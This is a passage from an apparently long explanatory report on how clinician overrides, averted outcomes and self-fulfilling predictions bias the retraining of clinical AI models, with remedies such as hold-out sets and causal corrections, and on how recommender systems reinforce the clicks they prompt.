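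In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, a study of children with brittle bones, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a Singapore study, the AI was right more often than not when it and the readers disagreed, in 55% of cases for consultants and 67% for junior residents.

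An override is therefore stronger evidence of a model error when the clinician is skilled, and weaker evidence when the model is already good. If the clinicians in the invented example also rejected 2% of the model's right answers, they would make 78 overrides, of which 60, or 77%, would be correct. If a better model were wrong on only 10 scans in 1,000 and the clinicians behaved the same way, they would make about 26 overrides, of which only six would be correct. A rule that treats every override as correct could make a strong model worse, even though it could improve a weak one.

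### Why clinicians override alerts

Hospitals have long seen doctors override the alerts that appear when they prescribe a drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, so a high override rate does not by itself show that the alerts were wrong.

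The override rate often depends on who receives the alert and when. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, emergency clinicians overrode 4% of alerts about painkillers that may not suit a patient's genes, while rheumatologists overrode 57%. Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that fires if a physician starts checking a patient's medication before the pharmacist has finished. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss correct alerts too.

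*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on an alert that advised primary care doctors on treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts, most often saying they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Their typed comments included "Pt refuses", "already discussed" and "x". Yet doctors who saw the alerts ordered the recommended care more often than a comparison group did (49.9% against 34.6%), so some had probably overridden the alert and then taken its advice. Some acceptances were misleading too. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug through the alert by mistake, and the patient pointed it out.

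Asking clinicians for a reason helps only if their answers are reliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) compared doctors' stated reasons with patients' charts. Of 121 appropriate overrides marked "will monitor as recommended", only 43 were followed by the monitoring. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so others may monitor more consistently. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, 37.7% of overridden alerts had no reason, and 68% of the typed comments were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

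### Cases that nobody checks

A biopsy or a year of follow-up can often establish what a scan showed, whether the clinician approved or overrode the model's output. But doctors order biopsies for the patients they worry about, and the model's output affects whom they worry about. This leads to selective verification, in which a confirmed answer is often available only for cases that someone chose to pursue.

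In another invented example, 100 patients have cancer and the model flags 70 of them. Doctors order biopsies for those 70 and for ten others on whose scans they notice something worrying. The biopsies confirm all 80 cancers, so the model appears to detect 70 of 80, or 87.5%, when it detects only 70% of the full 100. The remaining 20 patients count as healthy in the training data until their cancers are found some other way. Selective verification can also make a correct alarm look false if the doctor dismisses it and orders no further tests.

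Researchers can create the same gap by reviewing only disagreements. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software's output and the radiologist's report differed on 546 of 650 scans. A thoracic radiologist reviewed these and sided with the original report in all but two. This strongly supports the radiologists' reports where they differed from the software, but such a review cannot find nodules that both missed.

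### A clinical loop in Oslo

NeoMedSys, a platform built at Oslo University Hospital, lets radiologists correct a model's output and engineers retrain the model on the corrections. Liu, Nesvold and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*, tested the platform for three months in 2024 on 2,167 patients, of whom 154 had bleeding inside the skull. Staff sent each CT scan to the platform, and about three minutes later VIOLA-AI returned either an outline of the suspected bleed or a green circle if it found none. Radiologists marked false alarms and missed bleeds, and redrew poor outlines. Engineers then trained a new version and compared it with earlier versions on a fixed set of scans before releasing it. Longo, Merone and colleagues (2026), in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, cite the project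 as an example of disciplined human oversight, and warn that unsupervised retraining may change a model's behaviour without anyone validating the change.

Liu and colleagues highlight a rise in sensitivity from 79.2% to 90.3%, but radiologists' corrections can explain only part of it. Version 1 learned mainly from public scans, and version 2 from more public scans and older scans from local hospitals. Only version 3 learned from corrections made on the platform, and there were just 40. The online test used the study's 154 bleeds and the fixed test used 70 others, but both used the same 150 bleed-free scans.

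| Version | Sensitivity, online test | Specificity, online test | Sensitivity, fixed test | Specificity, fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 80.7% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| 2 | 83.1% | 88.7% | 98.6% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 90.0% |

On the online test, version 3 found about 11 more bleeds than version 2. That would be a good result from 40 corrections, but Liu and colleagues do not say whether the corrected cases were among the 154 in the test. If they were, version 3 was tested partly on cases it had trained on. All 40 contained bleeds, which might explain the extra false alarms on the fixed test, since training on more bleeds can make a model more likely to report them. It is also unclear why the same bleed-free scans gave different specificities in the two tests.

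The reference answers also came from signed radiology reports. Radiologists signed these an average of 35 minutes after the scan, so they could often have seen the model's output first. A bleed that both the model and the radiologist missed would not be among the 154.

### Getting better labels

The surest way to get a clinician's independent opinion is to record it before they see the model's output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the sessions with AI, each student gave one diagnosis before seeing the model's answer and a final one after, so the record separates the student's own view from the AI's influence.

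Doing this for every scan would take up clinicians' time, but a hospital can estimate the hidden errors from a random sample. In the first invented example, blinded readers who checked 100 of the 940 approvals would find about four errors. That result would be compatible with anything from about 10 to 93 wrong labels among the 940, so a larger sample would give a more precise estimate.

Second readers also need to be blind to the AI's suggestions. In the study of children's fractures, AI assistance raised the radiologists' agreement with one another from 0.52 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. They may have read the images better, but they had also all seen the same suggestions, so their opinions were no longer fully independent.

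Baltay and colleagues found that blind readers could change a study's conclusion. AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the public dataset's labels, which had also been used to train the model. A radiologist and two residents then graded the images without seeing those labels or the AI's answers, and after discussion classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance. The panelists' initial grades often differed, so although blind reading made their opinions independent, it did not make the images easier to grade.

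Recording a structured reason for each override can keep irrelevant overrides out of the training data. Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types and propose a different response to each.

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has stopped taking a drug, but the chart does not show it | Add the missing information to the model's input |
| Judgment | An experienced doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | Train the model on the correction |
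| Workflow | The doctor has no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Leave the override out of training |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the rule to the model's input |
| Capability | The clinician has never started a patient on the drug | Update the estimate of the clinician's skill and offer support |

Their software would infer the type from patterns of behaviour, which spares clinicians another form but adds another model that can be wrong. It would also give more weight to skilled clinicians. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

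P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ)[R(a′) − R(r)])

where R is the value of an action and σ converts any number into a probability. The clinician's skill in the relevant field, κ, runs from 0 to 1, and β increases with it. Suppose that the alternative is better by one unit. A clinician with a β of 3 would choose it 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 62% of the time, so the program can learn much more from the first clinician's choice. (These values are invented.)

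The software may discount a valid objection. If 35 of 50 doctors override a recommendation for a drug and the software attributes the overrides to inexperience, the recommendation stays in place. That is the right result if the drug is good, but not if the doctors have noticed a real problem. Singh and colleagues, who work for the company Altitude, have not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions.

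Skill is also different from independence, as the very experienced mammogram readers showed. A developer could instead weight approvals by independence, using blind reads to estimate how often people working in a particular way approve a wrong answer. One natural weight is the logarithm of the approval ratio in the invented example. If clinicians approve every right answer and 40% of wrong ones, the weight is 0.92. It rises to 2.3 if they approve only 10% of wrong answers, and it is zero if they accept every answer automatically.

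Some remedies for automation bias improve clinicians' accuracy without making their approvals and overrides more independent of AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one such remedy on 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. But a doctor who rejects a suggestion because the light is red may just be passing on those models' opinion. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that developers who mix clinicians' labels with AI-generated ones record the source of each label and include the AI-labelled cases in random audits. It also advises hospitals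 to ask vendors where their training labels came from.

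## What happens when a clinical model is retrained on decisions it influenced?

Clinicians may treat a patient differently after seeing a model's warning, and the treatment may change the outcome. A model retrained on the resulting records learns partly from its own effects. This is true even when the labels are recorded outcomes, such as a death or a transfer to intensive care, which seem safer than clinicians' approvals because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. The damage can be slight or severe, depending on how often warnings change outcomes and in which direction.

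### Two ways a warning can change an outcome

Suppose a model predicts which intensive-care patients will soon die, and it flags one who would have recovered. The doctors decide that further treatment is futile and switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The record now shows a correct prediction, so retraining makes the model more likely to flag similar patients. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this process in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020). In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), they called it error amplification, meaning that a model's mistakes enter the recorded labels and retraining reinforces them.

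Suppose the model correctly flags a patient who would die without treatment, and doctors save the patient. The record of this averted outcome shows a prediction of death followed by survival, which looks like a false alarm, so retraining on it makes the model less likely to flag similar patients.

| Without the warning | With the warning | What the record suggests | Effect of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
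| The patient would have lived | Doctors stop treatment and the patient dies | The warning was correct | More warnings for similar patients |
| The patient would have died | Doctors intervene and the patient lives | The warning was false | Fewer warnings for similar patients |

The hospital never observes what would have happened to a flagged patient without the flag. Whether the patient lived or died, the outcome might have been the same. Ordinary retraining treats every recorded outcome as if the model had not influenced it.

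### Retraining as a repeated calculation

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general description of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a developer keeps retraining a model on the outcomes that follow from its use, each new version is

θ_(t+1) = argmin_θ E_(Z∼D(θ_t)) [ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here θ_t is the version in use, and D(θ_t) is the mix of patients and outcomes that arises while clinicians use it. Z is one case from that mix, ℓ is the loss on that case, and the argmin picks the parameters with the lowest average loss. In ordinary machine learning D stays fixed, but in this setting it depends on the model in use, so the developer fits each version to outcomes that the previous version helped to produce. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimisation.

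One of their examples can be put in medical terms. Patients belong to a high-risk group (x = 1) or a low-risk group (x = −1). The model predicts a risk of death of 0.5 + θx, while the true risk is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where εθx is the prediction's effect on the outcome. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. The first version, trained before anyone used a model, correctly gives the high-risk group a 70% risk. Once doctors act on that prediction, the true risk rises to 74%. The second version therefore predicts 74%, which raises the true risk to 74.8%, and the figures settle at 75%. If warnings protect patients instead, ε is negative. With ε at −0.2, the predictions go from 70% to 66% to 66.8% and settle near 66.7%.

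Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when retraining would leave it unchanged, as happens in the example at a predicted risk of 75%. A stable model predicts accurately in the conditions it has created, but another model might have created better ones. Even the model with the lowest loss, after allowing for its own effects, may be a poor choice for patients, because the loss measures prediction errors rather than deaths. In the harmful version of the example, that model predicts a risk of 83.3% for the high-risk group, whose true risk then rises to 76.7%. Exaggerating the risk reduces the average loss because outcomes are easier to predict when the true risk is closer to 0% or 100%.

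Repeated retraining will settle if ε < γ/β, where ε now measures how far the data can shift when the parameters change. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change. The theorem doesn't cover most neural networks, because their losses don't meet the curvature requirement. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an extreme case, the model predicts death, so everyone gets treatment and lives. The next version predicts survival, so nobody gets treatment and everyone dies, and the third version predicts death again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of this research, describes a variant of retraining that prevents large jumps from one version to the next.

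*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an online algorithm, too, converges to performative stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This eases concern about erratic behaviour, but the stable model may still have learned its own effects.

### When false alarms come true

In simulations of error amplification, the recorded label ŷ follows a simple rule:

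ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if the model raises a false alarm and z = 1; otherwise ŷ = 0

Here y is the outcome that would have occurred without the model (1 means death), and z is a random draw that equals 1 with probability p, the chance that an error becomes the recorded label. This chance is low if doctors usually ignore false alarms, or if most patients survive the change in care. Adam and colleagues set p to 1 in most of their experiments, as a worst case that represents fully automated decisions. Even under full automation, p would rarely reach 1, because some patients would recover without intensive care.

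Both papers used about 31,000 samples from MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. In the 2022 paper, the models predicted death within 48 hours. The researchers first trained them on records from 1996 to 1998. Each year after that, they relabeled false alarms as deaths in that year's data, updated the models on it, and tested them on the next year's patients.

The usual measure of success in this research is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, updating the model yearly on clean labels gave a much higher AUC than leaving it unchanged. When the model's false alarms became positive labels in the training data, the unchanged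 model did better than the updated one.

The AUC may also not reveal the problem. In one experiment it stayed level while the false positive rate, the share of survivors whom the model flags, kept rising. After each update, the researchers reset the alarm threshold so that the false positive rate was 20% according to the recorded labels. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive and that the model flags 180 of them. All 180 are recorded as deaths, which leaves 720 recorded survivors, none of them flagged. To get back to 20%, the engineers lower the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. The model now flags 324 of the 900 true survivors, or 36%. If this continues with similar patients, the true rate reaches 49% and then 59%, while the recorded rate returns to 20% each time. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change.

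The type of update strongly affected the false positive rate. The rate rose fastest when the researchers took a single gradient step on the newest data alone, which was the closest of their methods to online learning. Retraining on only the past year's patients was also among the worst choices, although earlier research with clean labels had found it the best. The safest methods kept the original training data, which predated the model's release and diluted the false deaths. Doctors' scepticism also slowed the rise, because fewer false alarms came true when simulated doctors relied on their own judgement in some cases.

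Adam and colleagues then examined how design choices could limit the damage. Developers often choose the alarm threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed deaths against false alarms. On the Boston data, this gave a false positive rate of 0.19. A higher threshold, with a false positive rate of 0.09, had a slightly lower F1 score at first, but its average AUC was better after 2002. In the largest network tested, its F1 score eventually became better too.

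Model capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern a model can fit, mattered when there were many false alarms. At an initial false positive rate of 0.1, small and large models declined by similar amounts. At 0.2, a network with four hidden layers got worse much faster than logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. The large network had been the better model when it had enough data with clean labels, but its ability to fit fine detail hurt its performance when many labels were wrong. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining large networks, substantially reduced the decline.

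Frequent updating was harmful only when the researchers discarded old data. In a separate test, they shuffled the years and updated the model after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 samples. When they kept all earlier data, the final AUC was about the same for each interval. When they trained on a sliding window of recent samples, frequent updates did more damage, because the clean records eventually dropped out of the window.

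Lowering p was more effective than the researchers expected. A model with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a p of 0.5 initially produces as many false deaths as one with a rate of 0.1 and a p of 1, but its performance declined considerably less. Raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate removes only borderline false alarms, while the simulated doctors caught errors of every kind, including the most confident. Real doctors may catch fewer of the confident errors, since those may also be more persuasive.

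### When correct warnings look false

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a drug to show how preventing outcomes can bias a retrained model. A risk score rates patients on a certain drug as more likely to need emergency admission. Doctors take those patients off the drug, and fewer of them need admission. The hospital then trains a new score on each patient's original prescriptions and eventual outcome. Because most of the patients had stopped taking the drug, the drug looks safer than it is. If the new score replaces the old one, doctors may let patients stay on the drug.

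The first score estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for patients with characteristics X. The second estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the average outcome for the same kind of patient when doctors have seen the first score, ρ₀. The second score is therefore correct only while the hospital keeps the first in use.

A higher score leads to more treatment, which lowers the recorded risk, so scores tend to alternate between too high and too low as the model is retrained. In this invented example, the risk without treatment is 60%, and doctors act in one of two ways.

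| Version | Score if treatment increases gradually with risk | Score if doctors fully treat everyone above 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 60% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 10% |
| Later versions | Settle at 40% | Keep alternating |

In the first case, treatment lowers the risk by half a percentage point for each point of the score. The scores settle because each swing is half as large as the last. In the second, treatment cuts the risk to 10%, so every other version scores these patients as low-risk. Liley and colleagues prove that, when doctors respond smoothly to the score, scores keep oscillating if each extra point near the balance point lowers the recorded risk by at least one point. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so better statistics would not solve the problem. Even if the scores settle, they don't generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes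 for a given amount of treatment.

Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score in use, so that doctors act on it first and then on a new score that estimates the remaining risk. This makes the new score valid, but treatments accumulate with every version and may become unaffordable. In some of their simulations, the scores also behaved chaotically.

Many hospitals no longer have a period with no early warning score in use, so a developer's original training data may already include patients who avoided a bad outcome because staff acted on a score. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing early warning systems can distort the evaluation of new models.

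Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated averted outcomes with data from about 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. They divided each dataset into ten periods, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They then changed some deaths to survivals and retrained the model. The number of changes depended on the effective intervention rate, which is the share of correct warnings that prevent the outcome.

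In a model predicting death after admission to intensive care, a rate of only 5% reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With the threshold set to detect 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, which would have meant false alarms for many more survivors. Performance levelled off after one or two retrainings. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports that the mortality model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity in the published version of the study.

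These falls are surprisingly large for so few averted deaths, possibly because Vaid and colleagues also assumed some neglect. They changed the outcome to death for 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly left unflagged, as if staff had paid them too little attention. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died, a 5% intervention rate averts four or five deaths, and the neglect rule adds about four. The added deaths probably damage the model more, because they occur among the patients who looked safest. The simulation therefore doesn't isolate the effect of averted deaths.

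One model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that uses a model to prevent kidney injury and later trains a separate model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the second model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, the training data no longer included 185 of those deaths. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms when deaths are rare, fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

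### Evidence from CHARTwatch

The simulations depend on how often warnings change outcomes, which St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has tried to measure. Since October 2020, its medical wards have used CHARTwatch, an early warning system that predicts which patients are at risk of getting worse. The system is described in *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022). *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a May 2025 research poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying the clinicians and reviewing the patients' charts. The clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. Agreement was associated with later clinical action.

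Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and judged 10% the closest to what they had observed. For CHARTwatch, they estimated that averted outcomes would reduce the AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up. If every loss were close to that limit, five retrainings could reduce the AUC by nearly 10%. They derived the intervention rate from real patients but simulated the loss, rather than observing it after a hospital retrained its model. A hundred alerts from one hospital are also too few to measure the intervention rate precisely.

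The result is much milder than the worst-case simulations of error amplification, mainly because the mechanism is different. When p is 1, every false alarm becomes a recorded death. On a medical ward, a false alarm usually leads to an extra examination or blood test, which is unlikely to make the patient deteriorate. A correct alarm may prevent deterioration, but at St. Michael's this seems to happen only about one time in ten. The table applies each study's assumptions to 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would die or deteriorate without the model.

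| Simulation | Assumption | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adam and colleagues, false positive rate 0.19 | Every false alarm comes true | 171 |
| Adam and colleagues, false positive rate 0.09 | Every false alarm comes true | 81 |
| Vaid and colleagues | 5% of correct warnings work, and 1% of correctly unflagged patients die | About 8 |
| Colacci and colleagues | 10% of correct warnings work, and the model detects 70% of cases | 7 |

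In the first row, false deaths outnumber the 100 real ones, so the model's failure is unsurprising. The last two rows are harder to reconcile, because Vaid and colleagues found a much larger loss with about the same number of wrong labels. The assumed neglect may explain part of the gap, and so may differences in the models, patients and outcomes. For a ward alert like CHARTwatch, the Toronto estimate is the better guide, because at least its intervention rate comes from practice. It is of little use for judging a model that leads doctors to withdraw treatment.

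### Accurate and harmful

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking whether a model remains accurate can fail to detect such harm. In its hypothetical example, a cancer centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those whom a model predicts will live longest. The model learns from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

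With invented numbers, and equal numbers of patients in each group, the result could look like this:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model's AUC improves because the untreated patients now die sooner, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. Retraining would make the model look even better. The new version would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would keep withholding radiotherapy, and 30% would survive. Perdomo and colleagues would call this model performatively stable, and no one could tell from its accuracy that treatment could save lives.

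Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. When it directs effective treatment to high-risk patients, their outcomes become more like everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because of the lower AUC would lose a useful tool.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, is no better a test of whether a model benefits patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after release, it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. These proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals are more complicated, but even this simple setting shows that steady accuracy doesn't prove a model is safe.

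### Leaving out affected cases

The simplest remedy is to leave out of the training data any case that the model may have influenced. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulations, dropping every flagged patient worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths, which requires knowing the true outcomes. It was also the best method on the Boston data in 2022. More selective methods did worse. Adam and colleagues tested techniques for detecting mislabelled cases by measuring how much each case helps or hurts the model, and these did no better than chance on a dataset of credit risks. The false labels are hard to detect this way because they agree with the model's existing predictions.

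Dropping every flagged patient makes deaths rarer in the training data, and the only new ones left are those the model failed to predict. Colacci and colleagues tried removing only the flagged patients who did not deteriorate, since intervention may have prevented deterioration in some of them, and concluded that this may help. But this also removes ordinary false alarms, so every flagged patient left in the data is one who deteriorated, which could teach the model to be overconfident.

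A hospital could drop fewer cases if it recorded which warnings doctors had acted on. When Vaid and colleagues simulated this, the change restored most of the lost precision-recall performance but not the specificity. They also gave the model an extra input showing whether doctors had acted on a warning, but the model relied on it too heavily and did worse on new patients.

### Withholding the model from some patients

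A more reliable source of clean data is a hold-out set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate the score. The score can't influence these patients' care, so their outcomes show what happens without it. Liley and colleagues point out that the group also serves as the control arm of a trial, which shows whether the score helps patients. However, patients in the group lose whatever benefit the score provides.

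Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be and apply their method to a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. If the group is too small, the next score is inaccurate and everyone else suffers. If it is too large, too many people go without. Suppose that a perfect score would prevent ten bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, and that a score trained on n held-out patients falls short of this by 250/n. In a population of 10,000, the total number of bad outcomes that a perfect score for everyone would have prevented is

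0.01n + (10,000 − n) × 0.25/n

This comes to about 26 with 100 people held out, 10 with 500 and 21 with 2,000. The best size under these invented assumptions is about 500. In practice, the developer has to estimate both the score's benefit and how quickly the score improves with more data.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) objects that a permanent hold-out amounts to a trial that never ends. Once clinicians have built their routines around a tool and it has become part of standard care, withholding it may put patients at risk. The objection is strongest when there is already good evidence that the tool works, and many hospitals lack that evidence.

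Randomising for a limited time is a compromise. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' outcomes. This tests whether the model improves care, so it would have exposed the radiotherapy model that accuracy checks missed. Comparing outcomes before and after release would be cheaper, but other changes at the hospital could distort the result. The patients of caregivers without access would also provide training data unaffected by the model, as long as those caregivers didn't learn of its output from colleagues. But a trial takes time and many caregivers, and strictly speaking its result applies only to the version tested. After several updates, the hospital would need another trial or a good reason to think the first result still held.

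### Estimating what would have happened

If a hospital can't withhold the model from anyone, it can try to calculate what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues first show how misleading the raw record can be by simulating doctors who acted on warnings from an existing model of patient deterioration. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed.

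Their correction starts with the model's causal effect on the outcome:

CE(M) = CE(I | after) × P(I after) − CE(I | before) × P(I before)

I is the treatment that a warning prompts. CE(I) is the average change in risk the treatment causes among treated patients, and P(I) is the share of patients who receive it, before or after the model's release. Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 10% to 20%. Then CE(M) is −0.04 + 0.02 = −0.02, so the model prevents 20 cases of deterioration per 1,000 patients.

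Suppose too that the model flags 200 of the 1,000, and that 60 of those flagged and 20 of the rest deteriorate. The warnings seem to be right 30% of the time. Adding back the 20 prevented cases raises this to 80 out of 200, or 40%. The share of cases that the model detects rises from 60 out of 80 (75%) to 80 out of 100 (80%). In simulations with a million patients and 100 clinicians, Ansari and colleagues' corrected figures stayed close to the true ones. Without the correction, the share of warnings that were right was off by as much as 65% of its true value.

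The correction depends on how accurately the treatment's effect is estimated. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treated patients may do worse than untreated ones even if the treatment works. The analyst has to adjust for everything that influences both the decision to treat and the outcome, and no test can prove that nothing was left out. In the example above, if the treatment really lowered risk by only 10 points, the warnings would be right 35% of the time instead of 40%. The error grows with the number of extra treatments per warning. It nearly disappears where resources are fixed, as in a full intensive-care unit, because the model changes who gets a bed but not how many people do.

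The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts, and it applies to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or stay. Many ward systems update their scores throughout the day and would need an extended version. Ansari and colleagues list retraining among the method's uses, but their simulations test only its estimates of model performance. The method calculates how many flagged patients treatment saved but doesn't identify them, so it doesn't supply a corrected label for each patient. It may be more useful for showing that a model that appears to be failing doesn't need retraining.

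## How do recommender systems reinforce the choices they prompt?

A recommender system picks a few items from a large collection, shows them to a user and learns from the response. Because users can only click on what they see, their clicks reflect what earlier model versions showed them as well as their own tastes. A model trained on those clicks tends to recommend similar items again, which then get more clicks. This is another case of performative prediction. The cycle can take minutes on a video app, compared with months in a hospital, and nobody reviews the individual labels.

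### From a click to the next recommendation

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance's recommender of the same name turns clicks into updates. Most of the recommender's parameters are embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a single user, item or other category. A production model can take up several terabytes.

When the system displays an item, it logs the features, meaning what it knew about the user and the item at that moment. A second log records actions such as clicks and likes. Software matches entries in the two logs using a key unique to each request, and each matched pair becomes a training example. A shopper may buy something days after seeing it, so the system moves features still unmatched after a long time from memory to disk.

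Users ignore far more items than they click on, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored showings. Suppose users click on an item once in every 100 showings and the system keeps one in ten of the ignored showings. The training data then contain one click for every 9.9 ignored showings, so the model predicts a click rate of about 9%. To correct this when serving users, Monolith multiplies the predicted odds of a click by the sampling rate (one-tenth here), which brings the prediction back to 1%.

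As the model trains on this stream of examples, Monolith copies the changed embeddings to the serving model about every minute, and the rest of the network once a day.

Liu and colleagues used seven days of public advertising data to test how much the frequency of updates matters. They trained a model on the first five days, then split the last two into pieces and tested the model on each piece before training on it. Without updates, the model's AUC was about 79.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Updating every five hours raised it to 79.66, every hour to 79.78 and every 30 minutes to 79.80. Most of the gain came from updating every five hours, and updating every 30 minutes instead added only 0.14 points.

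In a week-long live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the AUC was 14 to 18% higher each day with online training than with batch training. The paper does not give the age of the batch model's data, so this much larger gain may come mainly from replacing a stale model rather than from updating by the minute.

Other large platforms have since disclosed similar cycles. The social network X (2026) published code for its "For You" feed in May, along with a small version of the ranking model. According to the model's documentation, *Phoenix*, the production version trains continuously on real-time data, and the published one is a frozen checkpoint. X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities of likes, reposts and other actions, with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The Chinese video app Kuaishou continually trains its recommender for live-stream advertising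 and periodically copies the new parameters to its servers, according to *TAGR* (2026). *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes streaming training at TikTok's Chinese sister app, where the index of advertisements refreshes at intervals of minutes.

*Gryphon-v2* (2026) gives the most exact timing for model updates. The recommender in its live experiment received an update every ten minutes and had typically trained on events less than an hour old. Offline research now imitates this frequent updating. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) tests models on 47 consecutive batches of TikTok data, each with 2.6 million training examples, because a single fixed test set would not resemble the conditions of a system that keeps updating.

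### Two equally good videos

A feedback loop can create an apparent preference even when users have none. Suppose videos A and B are equally good and start with one click each. The system shows each new viewer one of them, with a probability equal to its share of past clicks, and the viewer clicks it. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after a game in which a player draws a ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour.

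The first viewer is equally likely to see either video. If that viewer sees A, then A has two of the three clicks, and the second viewer sees A with probability two-thirds.

| Videos shown to the first two viewers | Probability |
|---|---|
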